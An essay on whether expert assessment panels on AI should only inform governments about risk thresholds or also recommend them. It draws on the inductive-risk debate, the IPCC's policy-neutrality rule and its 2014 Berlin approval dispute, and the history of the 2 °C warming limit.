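# Scientific Panels on AI: Whether They Should Inform Risk Limits or Recommend Them

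## What an assessment panel does, and what it takes to draw a line

An assessment panel is a group of experts whom governments ask to review existing research and report what researchers know, what they dispute and what they do not know. The panel runs no experiments of its own. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Artificial intelligence now has two global panels, the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. All three decline to tell governments which policy to adopt. The IPCC says its work should be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

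It is an open question whether the AI panels should also recommend limits on what AI systems can do or how much risk they carry. The question is pressing because the evidence arrives late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The case for recommending limits is that somebody has to name them, and the experts understand the systems best. The argument for only informing is that a limit also depends on how much danger people will accept, which expertise in machine learning cannot settle.

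### Thresholds, red lines and risk tolerance

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that requires a response, such as extra safeguards or a halt. A red line is a capability, behaviour or use of AI that nobody should allow. Risk tolerance is how much expected harm a society will accept, which is a value judgment rather than a finding.

An AI model could help a novice with no scientific training who is planning a biological attack. A developer might set a threshold at "meaningful" help and lock down any model that reaches it. A government might instead draw a red line and forbid the release of such a model, whatever its safeguards. Either choice rests on a judgment, usually unstated, about how many expected deaths people would accept in exchange for the same models' benefits to medicine and everything else.

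The idea of a red line comes partly from arms control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces it to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than manageable. Risk tolerance comes from industries that manage their risks and express the tolerance as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and one below one in a million broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets the nuclear limits, but the limits were not derived from reactor physics.

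AI developers seldom publish a comparable number. They publish capability thresholds instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety plans, treats each threshold as an implicit risk tolerance and asks developers to state the maximum risk they accept, ideally as probabilities and severities. It scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The paper acknowledges that the science of AI risk assessment is young, but a company that releases models has some risk tolerance whether or not it has written one down.

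A threshold is a loose stand-in, and a little arithmetic shows why. Roughly:

expected extra harm per year = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × harm if an attempt succeeds

A test of what a model can do mostly helps estimate the middle term, the rise in the chance of success. If twice as many people make the attempt, a society with an unchanged tolerance can accept only half that rise, even though the model is the same. This is what Jackson and colleagues mean when they call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. Uplift is improvement over what people could manage without the AI, and the biological threshold is usually worded as "meaningful uplift". They point out that this wording describes the right worry but includes no number that anyone could enforce consistently.

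### Five levels of commitment

A panel asked about the novice threshold could commit itself to varying degrees. Except for the research results, the sample statements below are illustrations.

1. Report evidence. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and on three of the four sets with an expert baseline they beat the experts. A panel can pass this on together with its limits. A computer task is not a laboratory, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a large randomised trial in a physical lab, began from the complaint that earlier hands-on studies were rare and had ten participants or fewer.

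2. Make a conditional statement. "If a government wants no released model to raise a novice's chance of success by more than a tenth, then a trial with a few dozen volunteers is too small to show whether a model complies." The panel vouches for the link between the goal and the consequence. It takes no view on the goal.

3. Compare options. The panel lines up several possible thresholds, say any measurable help at all, or help that brings a novice level with a trained practitioner. For each it sets out which models would be caught, what the safeguards would cost legitimate biologists, and how likely the threshold is to miss a real danger. Then it leaves the choice to governments.

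4. Recommend one line. "Developers should withhold any model that brings novices level with trained practitioners." To write that sentence the panel needs a view on how much lost research a given amount of protection is worth.

5. Impose a line. A body with legal power makes the threshold binding, and a developer who ignores it breaks the law.

Expertise is more or less enough for the first three. Imposing a line takes legal authority, which legislatures have and assessment panels usually lack. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53, for example, ties "catastrophic risk" to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No study could show that 50 is right and 40 is wrong. Recommending is the hard case because a panel that recommends a line makes the same kind of choice as the legislature without having its mandate.

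### Why evidence alone does not fix a line

Suppose a panel has done its work well and estimates the probability that a new model has crossed the novice threshold as p. Somebody must then decide whether to treat the threshold as crossed. Let C be the harm from a false alarm, in which the developer delays or locks down a harmless model and researchers lose the use of it, and let L be the harm from a missed danger.

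| | Line really crossed (probability p) | Line not crossed (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as crossed | 0 | C |
| Treat it as not crossed | L | 0 |

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, works through choices with tables of this sort, weighting each entry by its probability and adding along the row. Here, treating the line as crossed has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and treating it as not crossed has an expected cost of p × L. The alarm is the better bet when the first is smaller than the second, and rearranging gives the condition

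p > C / (C + L)

with a tie when the two sides are equal. If a missed danger is exactly as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the cut-off falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%.

Two governments could reach different decisions from the same finding, such as a 5% probability that the model has crossed the line. A government that considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm should let the model through, while one that considers it 99 times as bad should act. Neither would have misread the science, and another year of research that confirmed the 5% would not settle their disagreement.

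The table is a simplification. Safeguards impose burdens even when the danger is real, and they may not prevent all of the harm, so L should count only the harm that acting would have prevented, minus the burdens of acting. Putting C and L on one scale is the value judgment, because they come in different units and fall on different people. C falls on developers, on biologists who wanted the tool and perhaps on patients waiting for a treatment, while L falls on whoever an attack would reach.

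Better evidence still helps, and sometimes it is all a government needs. If expert estimates of a risk range from 2% to 20%, a government with a 1% cut-off should act whichever estimate it uses, and a government with a 50% cut-off should not act. Only governments with a cut-off within that range have to wait or choose which expert's estimate to use.

The worse case is deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on probabilities. One rule for that situation, which Jeffrey takes from the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to the table, this means raising the alarm whenever L is bigger than C, however far-fetched the danger. Jeffrey calls the rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", but allows that it is sometimes right and complains that nobody has said when. So thin evidence leaves the original value judgment in place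 and adds another, about how pessimistic to be.

Companies have already had to make these judgments. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In effect, those companies were using a low cut-off, because being unable to rule out a risk takes much less evidence than showing that it is probable.

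### Can scientists stop at the probability?

Philosophers call the underlying problem inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim that the evidence cannot completely prove. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this risk brings ethics into science itself. Because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, scientists have to decide how much is enough to accept or reject it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they need to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective.

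*Values in Science*, a handbook chapter in which Douglas restates the argument of a 2009 book, defends this conclusion but limits it. Scientists may use values to weigh false positives against false negatives and decide how much evidence is enough. They should not treat values as evidence when interpreting results, or people could accept findings because they would like them to be true. Fear of an epidemic can be a good reason to take a small study of novices seriously, but it is no reason to read a negative result as a positive one. Douglas also shows that the problem starts before anyone calculates a result. Toxicologists who examined the same slides of rat liver, from animals dosed with the pollutant dioxin, disagreed about which changes were malignant, and each had to classify the changes before a cancer rate could be calculated.

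Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. A physician about to inoculate a child needs more confidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus than a veterinarian about to inoculate a pet monkey, so no single verdict can suit both. The scientist should give each of them the probability and let them decide.

An international panel is much like Jeffrey's scientist, since it reports to many governments with different things at stake. The likeness is weaker where those governments need one common limit. If the laxest country permitted a model that helped someone release a pathogen, the pathogen would spread beyond that country, so one decision has to be made for everybody. Even then, the governments could make that decision together, without the panel choosing for them.

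Rudner had anticipated the reply. He wrote that stating that the probability is p means accepting that statement as a hypothesis, which also requires enough evidence. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to "accept" that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against the view and admitted that the difficulties together might be fatal to it.

The novice research illustrates Rudner's point. Zhang and colleagues report a figure of 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They chose the conventional 95% level for that interval, and another level would make it wider or narrower. The figure also depends on which tasks they chose and on their choice to compare AI users with internet users. These choices are reasonable, but a panel would have to make many more to turn such results into "a 5% probability that this model has crossed the threshold."

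Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, proposes a way around the problem that does not need probabilities. Scientists can weaken a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt, by giving a range, saying only that something is possible, or making the claim conditional on the contested assumption. Betz wants this for democratic reasons, because legitimate institutions should set a society's goals rather than a handful of experts. Douglas had already objected, in the 2009 book, that somebody must still judge whether the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that "the judgment that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment". Betz replies that a sufficiently hedged statement leaves too little doubt to matter in practice, just as policymakers don't worry about whether plutonium is toxic.

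Betz is probably right that such statements exist, but they may be of little use to a government. "It is possible that an AI system could help a novice plan a biological attack" is hard to dispute, but it is compatible with every threshold anyone has proposed. To be useful, the panel must say more, and whatever it adds could be wrong in a way that harms someone. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, sides with Rudner for similar practical reasons. She argues that advisers have to put their results in a form that policymakers can use.

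So a panel cannot avoid value judgments entirely, but that is not a reason for it to recommend risk limits. Choosing a 95% interval is a much smaller value judgment than choosing how many deaths to tolerate, and if the panel shows its working, a reader who dislikes the interval can recalculate with a different one. Conditional statements have the strongest case in the dispute. Betz likes them because the value judgment is in the "if" clause, which the scientist does not assert, and notes that Douglas favours them too.

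In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a chapter of the book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2007) distinguishes four roles an expert can play. The pure scientist stays out of policy, the science arbiter answers factual questions, the issue advocate argues for a preferred policy, and the honest broker sets out the available options and their consequences. By this scheme, a panel that compares options acts as an honest broker, and one that recommends a line acts as an issue advocate. Pielke does not object to advocacy itself, but warns against stealth advocacy, in which experts push a policy while presenting themselves as neutral reporters of the science. In a later series of posts on the framework, Pielke gives travel websites as an everyday example of honest brokers, since they show possible destinations without recommending one. Pielke would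 still leave the honest broker's job to committees, partly because every individual has biases and partly because experts often disagree about which options exist.

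## The IPCC's rule against prescribing policy

The IPCC did not begin with this rule. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the panel in 1988. That December, the UN General Assembly endorsed it in *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), resolution 43/53, which was adopted without a vote. The resolution asked for "a comprehensive review and recommendations" on five subjects. Two were the state of climate science and the social and economic effects of warming. The other three were closer to policy: strategies for delaying or limiting climate change, ways to strengthen existing international law, and elements of a future climate convention.

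For two years, according to Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, the IPCC was essentially the place where the world negotiated both the science and the politics of climate change. Several developing countries did not want it to work out climate policy for everyone, because participants from rich countries outnumbered theirs. In 1990 governments moved the political negotiations to a separate committee, which drafted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which countries still negotiate. In Mahony's account, the IPCC lost its policy role because of a dispute over representation.

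According to Leclerc's *Procedures*, the IPCC first adopted its *Principles Governing IPCC Work* in 1991, as a short text of twelve points, and adopted the current version in 1998. Under the 1998 version, IPCC reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", though they may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies (IPCC 1998). The panel kept that sentence word for word when it amended the Principles in 2013. The procedures attached to the Principles define the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials read, as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral" (IPCC 2013). The phrase "never policy-prescriptive" does not appear in the Principles and comes from the panel's description of itself, which Mahony quotes.

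Being neutral is harder than not prescribing policy. A report that described carbon taxes at length and left out regulation would prescribe nothing, but it would not be neutral. Neutrality is also harder to check, because readers have to consider what a summary leaves out and how it arranges the rest, not just look for sentences that tell governments what to do. Most criticism of the rule is about these omissions and arrangements.

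### How a report is made

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways of cutting emissions. Governments elect a bureau of experts to run each one. Under the 2013 procedures, a report goes through these stages:

1. Scoping. Governments, observer organisations and bureau members nominate experts for a meeting that drafts an outline. The member governments then decide whether they want the report and agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

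2. Choosing authors. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and the working group's bureau picks from the lists. It has to aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mixture of newcomers and veterans. The authors work unpaid.

3. Expert review. Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft. They put themselves forward, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, and the panel accepts those with relevant expertise.

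4. Government and expert review. Governments join the experts in commenting on a revised draft. Review editors, usually two to four per chapter, check that the authors deal properly with the comments. Leclerc traces this role to 1996, when critics accused some authors of breaking the panel's procedures to weaken sceptical views. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

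5. Approval. Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary. Then their delegates meet the authors and go through it line by line.

Governments approve only the summary line by line. They "accept" the long chapters, which means they consider them comprehensive and balanced but have not debated each sentence. Authors may have to adjust the chapters afterwards to match the approved summary.

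Everyone has to agree on the summary's wording. If they cannot agree, the Principles provide for the panel to explain the differing views and, on request, record them. Delegates can also delete the passage. Governments therefore have the most influence at the beginning and end of the process, and scientists have the most in between.

### Berlin, April 2014

Working Group III covers cutting emissions, so its reports come closest to policy. Its 2014 report had 235 authors from 58 countries and ran to more than 2,000 pages, according to Knopf (2014) on the blog RealClimate. Delegates from 107 governments spent six days in Berlin working on its 33-page summary. *Summary of the Twelfth Session of Working Group III* (Gutiérrez, Kosolapova et al., 2014) records who argued for what.

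On the first day, Saudi Arabia, with China's support, wanted the introduction to emphasise that the report did not recommend particular goals. Switzerland thought this unnecessary because IPCC reports are not supposed to be prescriptive. The delegates agreed to write that the report assesses options without recommending any.

After that, delegates used the rule to serve their own aims. Some developing countries wanted to remove a phrase about opening up markets because they considered it prescriptive. Austria appealed to the same distinction to protect the draft's finding that burning fossil fuels accounted for 80% of the growth in greenhouse gas emissions from 2000 to 2010. Saudi Arabia wanted to drop the words "fossil fuels" and cover 1970 to 2010 instead, which it expected to give a lower share. The approved sentence changed the framing but largely kept the finding. It attributes about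 78% of the increase since 1970 to fossil fuel combustion and industrial processes, with a similar share for 2000 to 2010.

Other findings were cut. The authors had charted emissions by the World Bank's four country income groups. They explained that researchers commonly group countries this way and that, of all the indicators they had assessed, income did most to determine a country's emissions. Several developing countries objected. According to press reports quoted by Dialogue Earth, they feared the graphs would let industrialised countries "reframe the discussion on how to share the burden of climate action". Developing countries accounted for most of the recent growth in emissions, but industrialised countries had produced much of the earlier emissions.

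*Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014) also gives, in Saudi Arabia's words, a statistical objection about countries that change groups over time. The objection has some force. If the authors sort countries by present income and trace each group's emissions back to 1970, a country that was poor in 1970 and industrialised quickly now sits in one of the higher groups, and its emissions will probably have risen quickly as well. The steep rise in that group's emissions then partly reflects how the authors chose its members. However, the authors pointed out that the alternatives, such as a simple split between developed and developing countries, would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remained low.

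A smaller group of delegates argued about this for three days. The authors offered to keep roughly the same groups and remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote on methods, but several countries refused. On the Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, the economist who co-chaired the working group, told the full session that there was no agreement. The delegates deleted three figures that used income groups and a fourth that showed emissions by region. They could not agree on replacement text, so they deleted the accompanying paragraphs. One country suggested telling readers which chapters contained the deleted material. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others opposed that, and the delegates also removed two existing references to those chapters.

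The material stayed in the full report and in its Technical Summary, which the authors write themselves. The IPCC (2014) recorded that Saudi Arabia and twelve other countries had reservations about the income groups. These countries included oil exporters such as Qatar and Iraq, but also India, Bolivia and the Maldives.

The deleted figures only reported evidence, the lowest of the five levels of commitment, so the rule against prescribing policy did not require their removal. They were deleted because the summary needed everyone's consent. A panel could refuse to recommend policies without giving governments a veto over its summary, so the two arrangements should be judged separately.

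Delegates cut text as well as figures. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the report's authors, complained publicly within days. Carbon Brief reported that he was surprised by how freely governments insisted on changes for political reasons. By his account, delegates removed almost 75% of the text in one section because they had to cut anything that made a single government uncomfortable.

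### Three views from the authors

That July the journal *Science* published three commentaries by some of the report's authors. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) summarised them along with interviews. The commentators all regretted something about Berlin but drew quite different lessons from it.

David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi defended the deleted data. They wrote that income growth was the factor most strongly correlated with emissions, and that without country-level data it is harder to see how trade affects emissions. Some of the deleted material had counted emissions where people consume goods rather than where factories make them. Victor told Howard that a firmer separation between diplomats and scientists would be ideal, but he could not imagine governments agreeing to one. At most, he hoped for small changes to streamline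 the process. He thought the public should look to individual governments and national climate assessments for concrete action on controversial subjects.

Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha thought complaints about government overreach rested on "a misleadingly simple interpretation". In their view, government approval gives the summary a weight that other technical reports lack, and insulating the scientists from governments would make the reports less influential. They wanted scientists and officials to talk more and to start earlier.

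Victor doubted that earlier talks would have helped. The working group had received 38,000 comments on its drafts, and almost none gave any sign of the coming fight over country data. This is decent evidence that another round of written comments would achieve little. It is weaker evidence about face-to-face talks, since a delegation may have no reason to reveal its objections before the final week. But the three days of talks in Berlin failed with everyone present, and the dispute came back eight years later. Bose (2022), in *IPCC*, reports that when governments approved the next Working Group III summary, the United States and Germany objected to the labels "developed" and "developing" countries because of their political significance under the UNFCCC. Several objectors in Berlin had wanted to use those same labels. Despite years of warning, governments had still not found a way to group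 countries that everyone considered neutral.

Edenhofer and Jan Minx, who ran the working group's support staff, compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators: scientists chart the routes to different climate goals, and governments choose one. But they did not think facts and values separate cleanly. They wanted future reports to set out different perspectives on policy questions and to examine how past climate policies had worked. In *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a press release from his Potsdam institute, PIK, Edenhofer denied that the document had become a summary by policymakers, but regretted the lack of agreement on material about past policies. He said the IPCC had to find a way to get assessments of policies into its approved summaries or become less relevant to policy.

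That proposal would require more of the IPCC than the rule does. An evaluation of past policies would identify failures even if it recommended nothing, and any government whose policy had failed could veto the sentence about it.

### What the rule protects

The strongest reason for the rule is that rival governments have to trust the same report. Saudi Arabia, which exports oil, and Saint Lucia, an island state that pressed for stronger language in Berlin, approved the same sentence about fossil fuels. If the summary had also recommended a carbon price or an emissions target, any government that opposed the recommendation would have had a motive to reject the science too. Developing countries had roughly this fear in 1990, and it would apply to any global panel whose experts come mostly from a few rich countries.

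Government approval adds to that trust, though it has drawbacks. Despite his criticism, Victor told Howard that when the IPCC makes a definite statement, such as that humans are responsible for most of the observed climate change, there is "tremendous consensus" behind it. Charles Kolstad, another economist who worked on the report, complained that "any diplomat can veto any sentence" but thought it would be a mistake to move policymakers away from the process. Officials who have spent a week arguing over a document know what is in it, and they would find it awkward to dispute it later at a climate summit.

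The rule also separates the IPCC's assessments from governments' negotiations under the UNFCCC. Keeping the two apart takes some effort because the same people can take part in both. At the Berlin session, the panel's conflict-of-interest committee advised that elected IPCC leaders should not take part in negotiations that use IPCC findings. Some governments rejected the committee's reasoning, replying that nominating those leaders was their prerogative and that developing countries have too few experts to staff two separate processes.

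### Value judgments in framing and metrics

Critics of the rule argue that IPCC reports contain value judgments even when they make no recommendations. This is a more practical form of the earlier dispute about inductive risk. It covers the choice of what to count and compare, as well as how much evidence is enough.

For example, the greenhouse gas totals in the 2014 summary weight each gas by the warming it causes over 100 years. Methane breaks down much faster than carbon dioxide, so a 20-year period would give more weight to methane and to the countries and industries that emit it. In Berlin, Brazil proposed a footnote, taken from another IPCC report, acknowledging that the choice of metric and period involves value judgments. The delegates settled on a statement that all metrics have "limitations and uncertainties". More research can reduce uncertainty, but it cannot settle the value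 judgment of how much the next 20 years matter compared with the 80 after them. In this case little depended on the choice, since one of the authors explained that the upward trend in emissions would look the same under another metric.

The IPCC's second assessment, in 1995, covered economists' estimates of the "value of a statistical life", which valued lives differently in different countries. Gutiérrez and colleagues recall that governments changed the text on this subject in the summary, and that some authors then dissociated themselves from it.

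The objection extends to the economic models behind the IPCC's scenarios. Yamina Saheb, an IPCC author, complained to The Intercept (2022) that in these models poor countries stay poor and rich ones stay rich, while the poor countries are supposed to accept huge changes in land use to absorb carbon. Bolivia similarly complained in Berlin that the report favoured markets and put economic rationality above other human values. Mahony describes a further worry about technologies for removing carbon from the air. Modellers relied on them heavily to keep ambitious targets achievable, and some governments then began to treat them as real options although nobody had shown that they would work at scale. No IPCC author had recommended these technologies, but a scenario can influence policy by making one future look normal.

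Governments disagree about where neutrality ends. In 2001 IPCC authors published a diagram, known as the "burning embers", whose colours deepen as risks increase with temperature. They meant it to help governments decide what counts as the "dangerous" interference with the climate that the UNFCCC aims to prevent. According to Mahony, a reviewer for the US government thought that even implying there was enough evidence for such a judgment came too close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers found the diagram too conservative. A US reviewer complained that the next version was far too normative, and a German reviewer wanted more about the 2 °C target.

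The better defenders of the rule concede most of this. Edenhofer and Minx reply that authors should state their assumptions openly and present rival viewpoints, so that readers with other values can use the results. The 2014 summary did some of this, in a passage approved by governments that acknowledged that climate policy involves value judgments and ethical considerations. This approach answers the critics when authors know which assumption matters and have studies based on different ones. It helps much less when nearly all the available models share an assumption, because an assessment panel does no research of its own and so cannot supply studies based on other assumptions.

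Still, a reader who disagrees with using a 100-year period to compare methane with carbon dioxide can redo the calculation with a different period, just as a reader of the novice research can use a different interval from the 95% one. A recommended emissions limit would be harder to rework because it combines many such choices.

### Whether neutrality lets governments off

Another complaint is that the rule suits governments too well. They commission the reports, agree the outlines and approve the summaries, and no panel ever tells them that their policies are inadequate. Victor told Howard that governments with the power of approval will use it to keep out anything "politically inconvenient". *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025) treats governments' written comments on draft summaries as attempts at influence that depend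 on national interests. Scientists may also censor themselves. Mahony cites Brysse and colleagues, who reviewed a range of IPCC projections and concluded that the panel tends to "err on the side of least drama".

The complaint is fair about approval but less fair about the rule, because an assessment can embarrass governments without recommending anything. The 2014 report found that the emissions pledges countries had made at Cancún did not fit the cost-effective pathways with a good chance of keeping warming below 2 °C. The report took the 2 °C goal as given and compared the pledges with it. A government could reply that it had never cared much about 2 °C, but few would want to say so in public. This method depends on governments having already agreed on a goal. If they have not, a panel that will not propose one can only describe what would follow from several possible goals.

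The rule has become harder to keep since governments set climate goals in the Paris Agreement of 2015, because the useful questions are now about which policies work and who should pay for them. Governments have also asked for reports tied closely to their targets, such as the one on 1.5 °C of warming. Bremer and Wagner, in *A Model at its Limits*, write that the IPCC "arguably faces an identity crisis" as it prepares its seventh assessment. Mahony suggests that the panel may have to modify or give up its claim to neutrality if it wants to become even more relevant. It could do so without prescribing policy, by stating which values each of its scenarios assumes.

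## How governments chose 2 °C and 1.5 °C, and what the IPCC contributed

Governments settled on a global warming limit of 2 °C and later added 1.5 °C. They used the IPCC's findings, but the panel never recommended either limit. At one point, governments credited scientists with a recommendation they had not made.

The search for a number began with the 1992 climate convention. Article 2, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, commits countries to stabilising greenhouse gases "at a level that would prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", meaning interference caused by humans. It adds that ecosystems should have time to adapt naturally, food production should not be threatened, and economic development should be able to continue sustainably. The article does not define "dangerous" or give a figure.

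*Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, gives three reasons why nobody could calculate a temperature limit from science alone: climate models are uncertain, impacts differ between regions and sectors, and people disagree about what counts as dangerous. Research can reduce the uncertainty and describe how impacts differ. But what counts as dangerous depends on how much risk people will tolerate, and governments left that question open in 1992.

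### Five reasons for concern

In 2001, the IPCC published the burning embers diagram to help governments interpret Article 2 without interpreting it for them. The diagram groups the effects of warming into five "reasons for concern" and shows each as a vertical bar against a temperature scale.

White marks temperatures at which the effects are neutral or small. Yellow marks harm to some systems, or risks that are low but no longer negligible. Red marks harm that is widespread, severe or both. The colours blend into each other because the authors were unsure at exactly what temperature each change belonged.

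*Assessing dangerous climate change* (Smith, Schneider and colleagues, 2009) later updated the diagram. The 2001 and 2009 versions change from yellow to red at roughly the following temperatures, in degrees above the level of about 1990.

| Reason for concern | Examples | 2001 | 2009 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | Coral reefs, tropical glaciers, small island states | 1–2 °C | Starts slightly above 0 °C |
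| Extreme weather | Heat waves, floods, droughts | 1–2 °C | Just below 1 °C |
| Distribution of impacts | Greater harm to some countries and groups | 2–3 °C | 1–2 °C |
| Aggregate damage | Total financial losses, number of people affected | 2–3 °C | No higher than just above 2 °C |
| Large-scale discontinuities | Loss of the Greenland or West Antarctic ice sheet | Above 4–5 °C | About 2.5 °C |

The planet had already warmed by about 0.6 °C before 1990, so a limit of 2 °C above pre-industrial levels sits at about 1.4 °C on this scale. In the 2001 version of the diagram, that falls in the middle of the change to red for the first two bars and well short of red for the other three. Governments could read the diagram correctly and still disagree, because one that cared most about coral reefs could conclude that 2 °C was too high, while one that cared most about the world economy could conclude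 that it was stricter than necessary.

The authors did not say which of the five bars mattered most. According to Smith and colleagues, they used expert judgment to combine several measures within each bar, but thought the bars could not be ranked objectively. The caption to the updated diagram says the colours should not be read as showing dangerous interference, which is a value judgment.

Mahony and Hulme (2012), in *The Colour of Risk*, interviewed eleven scientists who worked on the diagram between 1999 and 2009. Research on impacts was sparse in the early years, so the IPCC authors had to use personal judgment to decide where the colours changed. They also borrowed from a "traffic light" that Pier Vellinga and Rob Swart had published in 1991, which turned from green to amber at 1 °C above pre-industrial levels and to red at 2 °C. Vellinga and Swart were openly proposing targets. The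 IPCC authors considered a similar scale but dropped the green because it would suggest that some warming was safe.

In 2004 Michael Mastrandrea and Stephen Schneider used the diagram to estimate a danger threshold anyway. They took the temperature at which each of the five bars turned red and built a probability distribution from the five points. They called the red zones "a consensus estimate" of dangerous interference, and calculated that climate policy could cut the probability of such interference from about 45% to near zero. But using one point from each bar gives the five concerns equal weight, and the IPCC authors had declined to weight them. Both researchers also co-wrote the 2009 update, which warned against reading the colours this way.

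### Why the 2007 summary had no embers

For its 2007 report, the IPCC gave the chapter to a team of nineteen authors, led by Schneider among others. Zommers and colleagues note that only two of them had worked on the 2001 version. The team listed seven criteria for deciding which vulnerabilities were "key", including the size, timing and reversibility of the harm. It applied six and left out the seventh, the importance of whatever was at risk, because that judgment belonged to policymakers.

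The team updated the five reasons for concern in words, but the finished chapter did not contain the new diagram for which an early draft had reserved a place. The team presented the diagram only when governments met to approve the summary, which gave delegations a procedural reason to object. Schneider later said that "four fossil fuel dependent countries accepted the text but refused the figure", apparently because it was too much of a judgment. Grist, relaying the journalist Andrew Revkin's reporting, names the main opponents as the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Mahony and Hulme also mention the tight timetable and objections from senior figures in the working group as obstacles.

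The governments accepted the text even though it rested on the same kind of expert judgment as the coloured bars. The text could describe a risk as greater than before without specifying the level of warming at which it becomes serious, but a coloured bar has to turn red at a particular level.

Smith and colleagues published the diagram in a scientific journal two years later, with every change to red moved to a lower temperature. Some of the evidence for these shifts was that even rich countries had coped worse than experts expected with Hurricane Katrina and the European heat wave of 2003. Other shifts depended more on how Smith and colleagues handled uncertainty. The IPCC had medium confidence that 1 °C to 4 °C of further warming would partly melt the Greenland ice sheet over centuries or millennia, and they started the red at about 2.5 °C, the midpoint. With the same evidence, a team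 that thought missing a danger was much worse than raising a false alarm could have started it at 1 °C.

The IPCC has since made these judgments easier to check. Its next full assessment gave a confidence level for each change of colour, and Zommers and colleagues describe how two special reports in 2019 used formal procedures to collect the experts' views.

### How 2 °C became the limit

In *2°C*, Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011) found no single origin for the figure. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus used a doubling of carbon dioxide, together with 2 °C of warming, as a convenient reference case for weighing the costs and benefits of climate policy. He did not claim that this level was safe. The traffic light then presented the same figure as a danger threshold.

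In 1996 the Council of the European Union, where member states' ministers meet, declared that average temperatures should not rise more than 2 °C above the pre-industrial level. It added that carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 parts per million (ppm) should guide efforts to limit emissions. The Hong Kong Observatory's *What is the "2°C Target"?* traces the EU's figure to studies of impacts in the IPCC's 1995 report. Cointe and colleagues describe a less orderly process, in which several groups used the number for different reasons until repetition made it hard to avoid. The two accounts are compatible, because ministers can base a limit on scientific findings that don't specify one.

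The IPCC then cited the ministers in its 2001 report, which described 2 °C as a limit the EU had adopted and noted that this did not imply agreement that the matching concentration was desirable. Researchers studied the 2 °C limit because politicians were discussing it, and their studies made it more useful to politicians.

Its practical meaning changed a great deal in the meantime. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, and for decades most estimates fell between 1.5 °C and 4.5 °C. To a good approximation:

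eventual warming = climate sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ pre-industrial concentration)

550 ppm is about twice the pre-industrial level, so the logarithm is about 1 and the warming roughly equals the sensitivity. The EU's two figures are therefore consistent only if the sensitivity is 2 °C or lower, near the bottom of the range. At 450 ppm the logarithm is about 0.7, so the warming is roughly 1 °C for a sensitivity at the bottom of the range, 2 °C for a sensitivity of 3 °C, and 3 °C for a sensitivity at the top.

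By the late 2000s, negotiators usually paired 2 °C with 450 ppm instead of 550, which made the same limit much harder to meet. Even 450 ppm left a considerable chance of exceeding 2 °C. How large a chance to accept is a second value judgment, and Cointe and colleagues observe that political discussions mostly omitted the probabilities.

The EU revived its proposal for a 2 °C limit in 2005, but at first few others supported it. The Alliance of Small Island States mentioned 2 °C only to call it insufficient. Then the IPCC's 2007 report included tables showing how concentrations, temperatures and emissions cuts corresponded, and negotiators used them as templates. The same report also gave them reasons to doubt the limit, because some impacts looked serious well below 2 °C and the emissions cuts needed to stay under it looked increasingly unrealistic.

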